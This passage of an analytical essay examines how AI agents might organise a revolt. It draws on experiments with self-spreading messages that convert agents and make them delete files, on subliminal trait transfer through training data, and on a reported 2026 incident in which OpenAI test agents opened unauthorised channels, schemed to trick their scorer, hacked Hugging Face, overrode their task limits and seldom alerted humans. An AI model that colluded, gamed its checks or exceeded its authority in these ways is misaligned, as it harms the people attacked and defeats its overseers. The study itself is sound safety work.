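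In the liberation case described in most detail, Gemini agents stopped their assigned work, wrote manifestos, altered a shared program and set up scripts to keep their message in place. They also probed the computer system they were running on, though agents did this in only 1 of 20 trials. Nobody outside the experiment was harmed. Converted agents often discussed converting or "purging" those that had not joined, including in messages between two agents that had both started out unconverted.

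This looks more like a revolt than the talk on Moltbook did, because the agents gave up their assigned work and acted together. But a person had planted the aim, and nothing in the experiment shows that the agents had a grievance. The comparison between models also needs care, because the researchers developed the harmful messages against Gemini 3 Flash after their attempts with Claude Haiku 4.5 always failed. Messages developed against another model might have worked better on that model.

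### Ideas that change as they spread

The second experiment tested whether an idea could pass from agent to agent along a chain. Two agents exchanged messages for up to ten turns each. The researchers then wiped the converted agent's conversation, leaving only its files, and paired it with a new agent. Some ideas survived ten steps, but the harmful ones did not spread among Claude Haiku 4.5 agents.

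Many of the ideas changed as they spread. A message about AI rights lost its position on rights and became a general practice of treating other minds with respect. One about American dominance turned into concern for the stability of a common type of computer system. These weakened versions could spread as well as the originals, so a call to revolt might reach every robot in the country without any specific demand left in it. Messages that agents copied word for word changed much less.

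Papadopoulos and colleagues also tested four messages that asked for an action, from creating a file with a cryptocurrency advertisement to deleting a user's files. All four spread among both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash agents. A message tends to keep spreading when each convert converts more than one other agent on average. Agents that had stored the message in the file defining their personality converted the next agent 55% of the time, so meeting two new agents would be enough. Those that had stored it elsewhere succeeded 17% of the time and would need to meet six.

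More capable models were not always safer. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible to these messages as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune. Even when the message was in its own instructions, the model refused to pass it on, removed it and warned the other agent. Agents with no task or defined personality were easier to convert. Having a task helped mainly by distracting converted agents from spreading the message.

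A short warning about self-spreading ideas completely stopped the four action messages. The researchers then tried more than 150 new messages on warned Claude Haiku 4.5 agents, and none spread beyond one step. In many cases, a warned agent "cured" the converted one by persuading it to rewrite its own file. Resistant agents may therefore reduce the number of converts as well as block new conversions.

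The messages fall somewhere between persuasion and alteration. Papadopoulos and colleagues contrast them with earlier attacks in which a shared memory copied text automatically or a string of characters forced a model to repeat it. The agents in their study could discuss the message and refuse. But if an idea spreads equally well after losing its content, agents are probably not adopting it on its merits.

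The conditions favoured spreading, since the agents had little else to do and could edit their own standing instructions. In a simulated social network, where other posts competed for attention, the same method produced no successful message. A version that also used conventional malware spread moderately well among Gemini 3 Flash agents. A search of posts on the real Moltbook up to 18 March 2026 found about 2,000 attempts by about 400 accounts to start something similar. In the most prominent case, seven accounts that appeared to be under common control made most of the posts, and the other accounts stopped soon after those seven did. The religion about crustaceans lasted a little longer without its main promoter, but people may have helped to spread it.

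### Traits that pass through training data

A robot can read a message and reject it, but in 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported a form of influence, which they called subliminal learning, that gives a model no idea to consider. They told one model, the teacher, that it loved a particular animal, such as cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then removed everything except the numbers and trained a second model, the student, on the result. The student named the teacher's animal as its favourite more often than it had before training.

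Cloud and colleagues attributed this to the models' shared starting point. If student and teacher begin with the same weights, training the student to imitate any of the teacher's output can move its weights toward the teacher's, which may change other traits too. They found no transfer between models that started from different weights.

Later experiments partly disagree. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between the Qwen and OLMo models in either direction. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found weak transfer even between models with different designs. They compared students trained on numbers from a biased teacher with controls trained on numbers from an unbiased model, and counted the runs in which a student's preference was stronger than every control's.

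| Relationship between teacher and student | Runs in which the student beat every control | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found it only when they trained a small add-on to the model, a method called LoRA. It disappeared when they retrained all the weights, and usually weakened or vanished when they tested the student with different instructions from those used in training. Tang and colleagues found the effect after retraining all the weights of a small Pythia model, so LoRA can't be the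 whole explanation. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the original result but found essentially no effect in Ministral.

These experiments concern preferences for animals and the like, and nobody has shown that a wish to revolt would pass in the same way. Suppose it did, and the first maker trained next year's robots on this year's household records. One rebellious robot's harmless-looking shopping lists might then shift the aims of new robots that share its starting weights, while having little or no effect on other makers' robots. The new robots would have no message to reject, and the rebel might not know that it had influenced anyone. Ordinary conversation wouldn't spread the trait this way, because it doesn't change the listener's weights.

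### How similar different makers' models are

Having five robot makers protects a country from conversion only if their robots have different weaknesses. Several studies have tested whether models from different companies are alike, but they compare what the models write or predict, not how they could be hacked.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that models from different makers give very similar answers to open-ended questions. In its best-known example, 25 models each produced 50 metaphors about time, which supposedly formed two main groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

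In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to compare time to something. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, but the rest used many other comparisons, including a pickpocket and a glacier. Time also drew some of the least varied answers of the 12 topics they tried.

Schaeffer and colleagues also questioned the measure of similarity, a score that reaches 1 when a model's numerical representations of two texts' meanings point in the same direction. *Artificial Hivemind* used 0.8 as its main threshold for convergence, but between 20% and 32% of pairs that answered the same question with different ideas also scored above it. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two or three times as often, so this problem does not explain all of the similarity. Nobody had collected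 human answers for comparison, and Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the hivemind is real.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions whose outcomes were already known. Each pair of models had errors with a correlation between 0.74 and 0.82, where 1 would mean the errors rose and fell together perfectly. Some answers may have been in the training data. The measure also exaggerates similarity because every model's predictions are scored against the same outcomes. Two forecasters who gave a 50% chance every time would have perfectly correlated errors, even if excessive caution were the only flaw they shared.

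As *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues, any such finding depends on which models and questions the researchers choose, and on how much agreement they would expect from independent models. Even a good measure of similar answers wouldn't show whether one message could convert every design. *Mind Viruses* gives more direct evidence, since its liberation message converted agents running on three companies' models but failed on those of two others. A population may therefore have fewer separate defences than it has model makers.

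### Converting the rebels

Owners can use the same weaknesses against a revolt, and a maker that still controls updates and backups can restore the rebels directly. In the example where R is 4, restoring more than three quarters of converts before they reached anyone else would bring R below 1. Rebels could block all updates, but they would then have to repair their own flaws, and another faction might exploit a flaw before they fixed it. In *Mass Effect 2*, the heretic geth have a virus that could make the other geth share their views, and the player can use it on the heretics instead.

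Faction B might find it easier to convert A's robots than to fight them or bargain for their land. Hacking would also make alliances less reliable. Earlier, B doubted A's promise because A might gain by breaking it. If robots can be hacked, A can make a credible promise that suits its present aims and still break it after someone changes those aims.

Suppose ten robots plan a revolt for a month, and each has an independent 1% chance per day of an outsider altering it. Each has a 74% chance of lasting the month unaltered, but the chance that all ten do is about 5%. If they acted after one day, the chance that all ten were unaltered would be 90%. Hackable plotters therefore have reason to act quickly and tell few others, although a large revolt usually needs time and many participants. If the ten ran on the same weights, and there were a 1% chance per day of a single attack altering them all,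 the chance that they all lasted the month unaltered would rise to 74%. But a successful attack would make the whole group change sides at once, leaving no unaltered member to give a warning.

Robots could protect themselves by refusing to act on outside messages, but then nobody could recruit them by honest argument either. The warning in *Mind Viruses* told agents to refuse any message that asked them both to do something and to pass the message on. A union leaflet is the same kind of message, so an owner could use such a warning to protect robots from hackers and also to keep them from organising.

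## What AI agents did when they found one another in 2026

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on another company. No outsider had recruited them or altered their aims. The incident is probably the best evidence so far of how AI agents organise when nobody tells them to. But the agents were trying to pass a test, not to escape, and nobody has shown that they can feel anything.

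The fullest public account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They obtained about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. They base their claims about what an agent believed or wanted on what it wrote in those transcripts and what it did next.

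Most of the transcripts were extremely long, so the investigators left most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that also took part in the attack. METR warns that these readers often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying and may have exaggerated how well the group coordinated. The message counts are therefore more reliable than the accounts of motives. OpenAI also set the period under investigation, which ended on 13 July, and could remove non-public information before publication.

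### A test that many agents could not pass

The agents were taking ExploitGym, which tests whether an AI system can break into a program through one particular flaw. OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on 7 July. The test's designers had unintentionally included many impossible tasks. They estimate that in 30% to 40% of the programs, the specified flaw doesn't provide a way in.

One agent, which named itself PHASEONE10841, concluded that its task was impossible. It had noticed that many other agents were getting software from the same store, and it left a message there asking for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. "We've found other agents!" one of them wrote in its reasoning. PHASEONE10841 misunderstood its own part in this, believing that many agents had discovered messaging at the same moment.

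It was partly right. Other agents had opened a smaller channel about five hours earlier, and agents had also used the store to communicate in June. OpenAI had replaced the store on 6 July, erasing every message, and then let testing resume. New agents were communicating again within about a day, with no old messages to guide them. If household robots were as inventive, a maker that shut down their channel might gain very little time.

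The agents with impossible tasks worked together on ways to trick the test's automatic scorer into passing them. On 11 July, hundreds of agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly because they hoped to learn how the scorer worked.

The agents did all this because they misunderstood how the test was scored. They had worked out the answers to their tasks within hours, but they had also read the published paper about the test. They inferred from it that the scorer would inspect their transcripts and reject any answer they had found in the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the test didn't inspect transcripts for this, so they could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

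### How the attack spread

About 20% of the agents on the channel were working on the project before one agent showed a way into Hugging Face. Within hours the share had passed 90%. This figure covers 533 agents that had been on the channel for at least four hours when the attack began. METR notes that some of them may have taken part only briefly. Agents that arrived during the attack also joined quickly.

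The pattern looks like the cascade in Granovetter's riot. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside the scope of its task, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." But the discovery had also improved the chance of success, so agents might have joined even if each had thought it was acting alone. An experiment could separate the two effects by telling some agents about the discovery but not how many others had joined.

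The 90% figure also covers only agents that had already found an unauthorised channel and stayed on it, usually because they had an impossible task. The 700 attackers were a local faction. OpenAI has not released the exact number of agents it launched, but if there were 20,000, the attackers made up 3.5% of them. The transcripts come almost entirely from agents that used the channel, so they can't show how many of the others would have joined if they had found it.

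### Why agents joined

The investigators had their analysis agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label the reasons each one gave for joining. Most of the 100 gave several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining access or resources that the group could share | 66 |
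| Looking around for anything useful | 44 |
| Following an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Restarting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping peers or strengthening the group | 21 |

METR had no time to check these labels in detail. If they are roughly right, most agents joined because they hoped to improve their own results, and only about a fifth mentioned helping others. Yet agents also shared discoveries when doing so brought them no clear benefit. One reasoned that keeping a discovery to itself might be unfair to agents with their own deadlines.

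A small fraction of agents stayed focused on their own tasks. But the investigators noticed no agent that tried to free-ride by urging others to do the generally useful work, or by getting agents with different tasks to work on its own task. In the free-rider calculation, a robot stayed out of a revolt because it stood to lose far more than it could gain by joining. These agents lost almost nothing by posting a discovery, and they had little reason to expect punishment for taking part in the attack. Many also thought they would fail anyway. Their cooperation is therefore weaker evidence of generosity than the same behaviour would be from agents with more to lose.

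The attackers were also very much alike. About 95% ran on one experimental model, which OpenAI calls its "highly-persistent internal model", and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol agents made up a larger share of those on the channel, 122 of the 1,196 whose transcripts OpenAI found by searching for use of the channel. Those figures would mean that about 29% of the Sol agents joined the attack, compared with 62% of the others. The percentages are rough, and many Sol agents may have finished before the attack began. Both models also came from OpenAI, so the comparison gives little idea of what another company's agents would have done.

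Training may have made the agents more likely to help one another. One researcher told METR that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, but the investigation didn't examine this. In *The Crowd in the Machine*, which compares the agents with people in disasters, Simon (2026) reports that OpenAI has proposed a similar explanation. OpenAI suggests that a habit learned in multi-agent training carried over to situations where nobody wanted it. This explanation would support the idea that team training creates loyalty between copies, but nobody has compared these agents with copies that trained alone.

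*When Models Identify as a Swarm*, an online essay, suggests that talking to the group over the channel may have led agents to identify more and more as members of a swarm. Many did write about "the collective" and their "peers". But they also chose separate names, and when they called another agent an "exact duplicate", they meant that it had the same task, not the same weights. They formed teams based on shared tasks. Sharing a task seems to have mattered more to them than sharing a model, though nearly all of them shared both.

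### How some agents came to direct others

PHASEONE10841 had a limited budget for its run. About ten hours after it opened the channel, an agent with the same task and a much larger budget introduced itself. PHASEONE10841 sent its notes to this agent and told it what the group had learned.

The successor decided to delegate, "not own everything". It sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the channel while it was active, and agents that accepted them often passed part of the work to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had at some point received work that began with one of its assignments. Nobody had appointed it, but it had the advantages of more time than most agents and the notes it had inherited. The agents that followed its instructions could have ignored them, so the group was more like an organisation than a hive mind.

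Other coordinators led the attack on Hugging Face. One had discovered something that gave the group deeper access, and another called itself LILY. They divided the attackers into "lanes", each with its own job. The successor also sent out some assignments, but seems to have lost interest when they produced nothing it could use to trick the scorer.

The analysis agents identified eleven main coordinators of the attack, all of which had stopped running by early on 12 July. Activity then fell sharply, before Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on the 13th. The loss of the coordinators may not explain the drop, because a large share of the other agents stopped at the same moment, for reasons METR couldn't establish, and the attack had so far revealed little about the scorer. The incident therefore can't show whether removing a few coordinators would end a machine revolt.

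### Agents that risked their own tasks

Some of the group's experiments could make an agent fail its own task. An agent might have to disable the program it was supposed to break into, or arrange for a report to reach the others only after its run had ended. The successor appointed recruiters to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to volunteer.

One agent had a very large budget left and worried that an experiment would end its chance of passing. Others urged it to "SACRIFICE_FINAL_NOW", and it eventually agreed, reasoning, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another agent tried to delay an experiment it had promised to run by two hours. A third agent told it that the results would save hundreds and asked it to honour its commitment. In its reasoning, the agent that had made the promise described a gut feeling against throwing its budget away but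 concluded that fairness required it to keep its word, though METR couldn't confirm that it did.

Both agents believed they were already "poisoned", the group's word for an agent that had seen its answer in a way the scorer would reject, so they thought they had little to lose by volunteering. Suppose a pass is worth 1 to an agent that thinks it has a 2% chance of getting one. By ruining its own task, it gives up an expected 0.02. If the experiment has a 1% chance of letting 300 other agents pass, their total expected gain is 3. The agent will volunteer if it gives each of them at least 0.7% of the weight it gives itself.

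In reality, the agent could have passed by handing in the answer it had seen. Its true loss from the experiment was therefore close to 1, and it would have needed to give each of the others about a third of the weight it gave itself. A false belief about the scorer could have made an agent with only slight concern for others appear to sacrifice itself. Similarly, robots that wrongly believed their maker was about to scrap them might join a revolt out of only slight concern for the others, because they would think they had little to lose.

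Not every agent accepted the risk. One proposed an experiment that others then carried out to their own detriment. It prepared its own version, but estimated that the danger to its task outweighed the small benefit and removed it minutes before submitting its work. After one agent tried a risky experiment at another's urging and never reported back, the rest warned one another not to repeat it.

i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (November 2026) reported three possible explanations for the agents' behavior from Or Rubin, a sociology researcher at Tel Aviv University. Developers train AI systems to be agreeable, so the agents may have given in to pressure. They may have been following the many examples of solidarity in human writing. Or they may have learned the behavior from multi-agent training, which can reward a group even when one member loses.

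Rubin treats all three as hypotheses. Pressure could explain the agent that tried to delay, but it is a less convincing explanation for the agents that ran similar experiments on 9 July, before the successor appointed its recruiters. Human writing and team training are harder to tell apart, because both would produce agents that volunteer without much persuasion.

### Conflicts and signed messages

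The agents developed rules for sharing resources. An agent could declare itself the owner of something, call a HOLD to make others wait, or VETO a proposal. Once, a shared file disappeared and its owner didn't respond. Another agent had a copy, but only the owner was supposed to replace the file. The agent with the copy looked up how the group had handled a similar case, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked it.

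The rules worked less well elsewhere. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a riskier plan, then treated their silence as consent. Another called a HOLD, found that someone had changed its work anyway, and blamed a reckless or malicious agent. Others wasted effort duplicating one another's work or preparing for events that someone had confidently but wrongly predicted.

Some conventions arose more than once. On 9 July an agent created a personal mailbox, which nobody used. About five hours later another agent invented the same thing, apparently without seeing the first, and this time the idea spread. Agents this similar may be able to settle on a common practice without much discussion, as the Anthropic agents did when they chose the same names for their files. But their similarity may also lead them to overwrite one another's work.

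Any agent could post under any name. On 13 July, one agent admitted that it had confused two names, posted as another agent and accidentally triggered something. Another worried that an impersonator might be doing this on purpose. That morning, agents began to sign important messages. Each signer kept one key secret and published a matching key, which anyone could use to check that the holder of the secret key had signed the message and that nobody had altered it. By the end of the day, agents had published keys under 19 names and signed 429 messages.

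Signatures would help rebels avoid following forged orders. But nothing had linked a key to a particular agent, so one agent could have published several keys and posed as a crowd. A signature also can't show that its owner still has the same aims as it did yesterday, which matters if outsiders can hack the agents. And signatures only help agents that check them, while at least one agent appears to have acted on a signed message without checking it.

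### Agents that refused

At least one agent stayed out of the attack. It inferred that another agent was doing something malicious and decided to avoid it. A second agent could have deleted or restarted some of Hugging Face's machines and chose not to for ethical reasons, though it kept using stolen credentials. According to Simon, OpenAI reported that some agents "walked away" from the group, but he doesn't say how many.

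Agents occasionally restrained one another too. One asked the group whether it could email a researcher to request access to a dataset. Another vetoed the idea because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first agent complied. The agent that vetoed it appears to be the same one whose discovery had set off the attack, so it was apparently willing to help break into a company but not to deceive an individual by email. Overall, METR found that ethical doubts appeared in the agents' reasoning but rarely changed what they did.

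The investigators also searched all the transcripts for agents that considered alerting a person. They found between three and six, less than 0.5% of the total, and none contacted a person. One decided that reporting exposed credentials wasn't its task. Others saw no easy way to contact anyone and didn't look for one. Some agents took their concerns to the channel instead, as if the other agents were the proper authority.

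A single report might have exposed the attack. If each of the 700 attackers had an independent 1% chance of alerting someone, the chance that all of them stayed silent was less than one in a thousand. If each had a 0.1% chance, the chance of complete silence was about 50%. So each agent was probably very unlikely to report the attack, or the agents' decisions were not independent. Near-copies with the same instructions would tend to have the same reasons for silence.

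This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to control AI systems by having them inform on one another. But these agents had no reward for informing and no obvious place to send a report. A fairer test would give agents a clear way to reach a person and include agents from several makers, which might not all find the same excuse for not reporting.

### An earlier gathering on a German wiki

The July agents were not the first OpenAI agents to organise in this way. Simon, who works in security at Microsoft and previously studied how people communicate in emergencies, compares them with a group that began gathering in May on DseWiki, a dormant German-language programming site. OpenAI had given these agents permission only to read the web, but they found a way to write on the site while doing timed research tasks. They made about 17,000 edits under more than 3,700 names, sharing answers and ways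 around their restrictions. One agent could have used several names, so the number of participants is unknown.

When a moderator began deleting pages in alphabetical order, agents made backup copies with names beginning "ZZZ". The Nightingale Collective later reconstructed the activity but couldn't determine whether the agents' tasks were training or a test. Simon's sources describe no leaders on the wiki and no agents that gave up their own chances for others. The two incidents shared a developer, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

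Simon argues that both groups behaved like people whose normal communications have failed in a disaster. Such people gather on any channel that still works, improvise roles and rules, and help strangers at some cost to themselves. The comparison describes the agents' behaviour well but doesn't explain it. OpenAI had never given the agents a channel, so they hadn't lost one, and unlike people in a disaster, they all had the same weights. Simon accepts that training and the tasks themselves may have shaped what the agents did.

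His distinction between three questions is more useful for thinking about revolt: whether a group coordinates well, whether its beliefs are true, and whether it stays within its authority. Success at one doesn't imply success at the others. The July agents coordinated fairly well, but they were wrong about the scorer and knowingly exceeded their authority.

Signed messages couldn't correct the mistake about the scorer. They could show which agent had repeated the claim, but most agents that confirmed it had got it from the same paper or from one another, so agreement grew without any new evidence. In the same way, a million robots that had all read one forged memo might agree that their maker plans to scrap them next week, and better coordination would only make the resulting revolt larger.

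Simon also suggests that these agents achieved more together than those on Moltbook, where most conversation led nowhere, because they had a hard task that made cooperation worthwhile. Such a task can't be enough by itself. In a set of tests called Silo-Bench, agents could succeed only by combining what each of them knew. They communicated a lot, but groups of 50 or more never solved the hardest problems. The July agents also failed at their main project. By 13 July they still hadn't found a general way to trick the scorer, and the investigators couldn't tell how much of the coordination had helped and how much had been a distraction.

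### Why the attack was not a revolt

The July agents broke OpenAI's rules together because they wanted its scorer to give them a pass. They weren't trying to end OpenAI's authority over them, and in a sense their goal depended on it. None of the reasons in the table concerned how OpenAI treated them. They often reasoned about getting past automatic security checks, but METR found only rare and weak signs that they were trying to hide from people.

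An impossible task might still have produced something like a grievance. Simon cites an experiment in which Anthropic researchers strengthened a pattern of activity they had labelled "desperation" inside a model, and the model cheated more often on an impossible coding task. The researchers stress that their result doesn't show whether the model felt anything. Something similar could have happened in July, but nobody has tested for this in the model behind most of the attack, which OpenAI has shut down and encrypted.

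The agents wanted only to pass a test, but by 13 July they also had administrator access to part of OpenAI's own systems. The investigators don't know whether the agents used it. Agents can therefore acquire some of the means for a revolt without wanting one. OpenAI could have removed much of these agents' motive by removing the impossible tasks, but that would not have satisfied agents that wanted their freedom.

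The agents' aims were also unusually easy to reconcile. Each wanted a pass for itself, but one agent's pass took nothing away from another's, and a single method of tricking the scorer would have worked for all of them. Rebelling agents from different developers would have harder questions to settle, such as who gets the land or the power stations, and the incident did not test whether agents could agree on those.

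In *The agents, they just want to talk*, the blogger snats describes an informal experiment in which agents did compete for something scarce. Five agents running on GPT-5.6 were told to survive as long as possible. Each had a limited supply of tokens, the units of text a model produces, and could take more from a shared pool. In one run, where each agent started with 5,000 tokens, the agents first raced to claim the pool but later left one another notes and tried to collaborate.

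In another run, each agent started with only 2,000 tokens and had to sign its messages in a single shared file. The agents again raced for the pool, then plotted against one another and began to steal. One took 1,750 tokens from another. Too much changed between the runs to tell whether scarcity, the signatures or chance made the difference. A few runs with five agents prove little, but they show that copies of one model can turn on one another when each has to secure its own survival. Household robots across a country might all share a trick for fooling their maker's inspectors and still fight over batteries after escaping.
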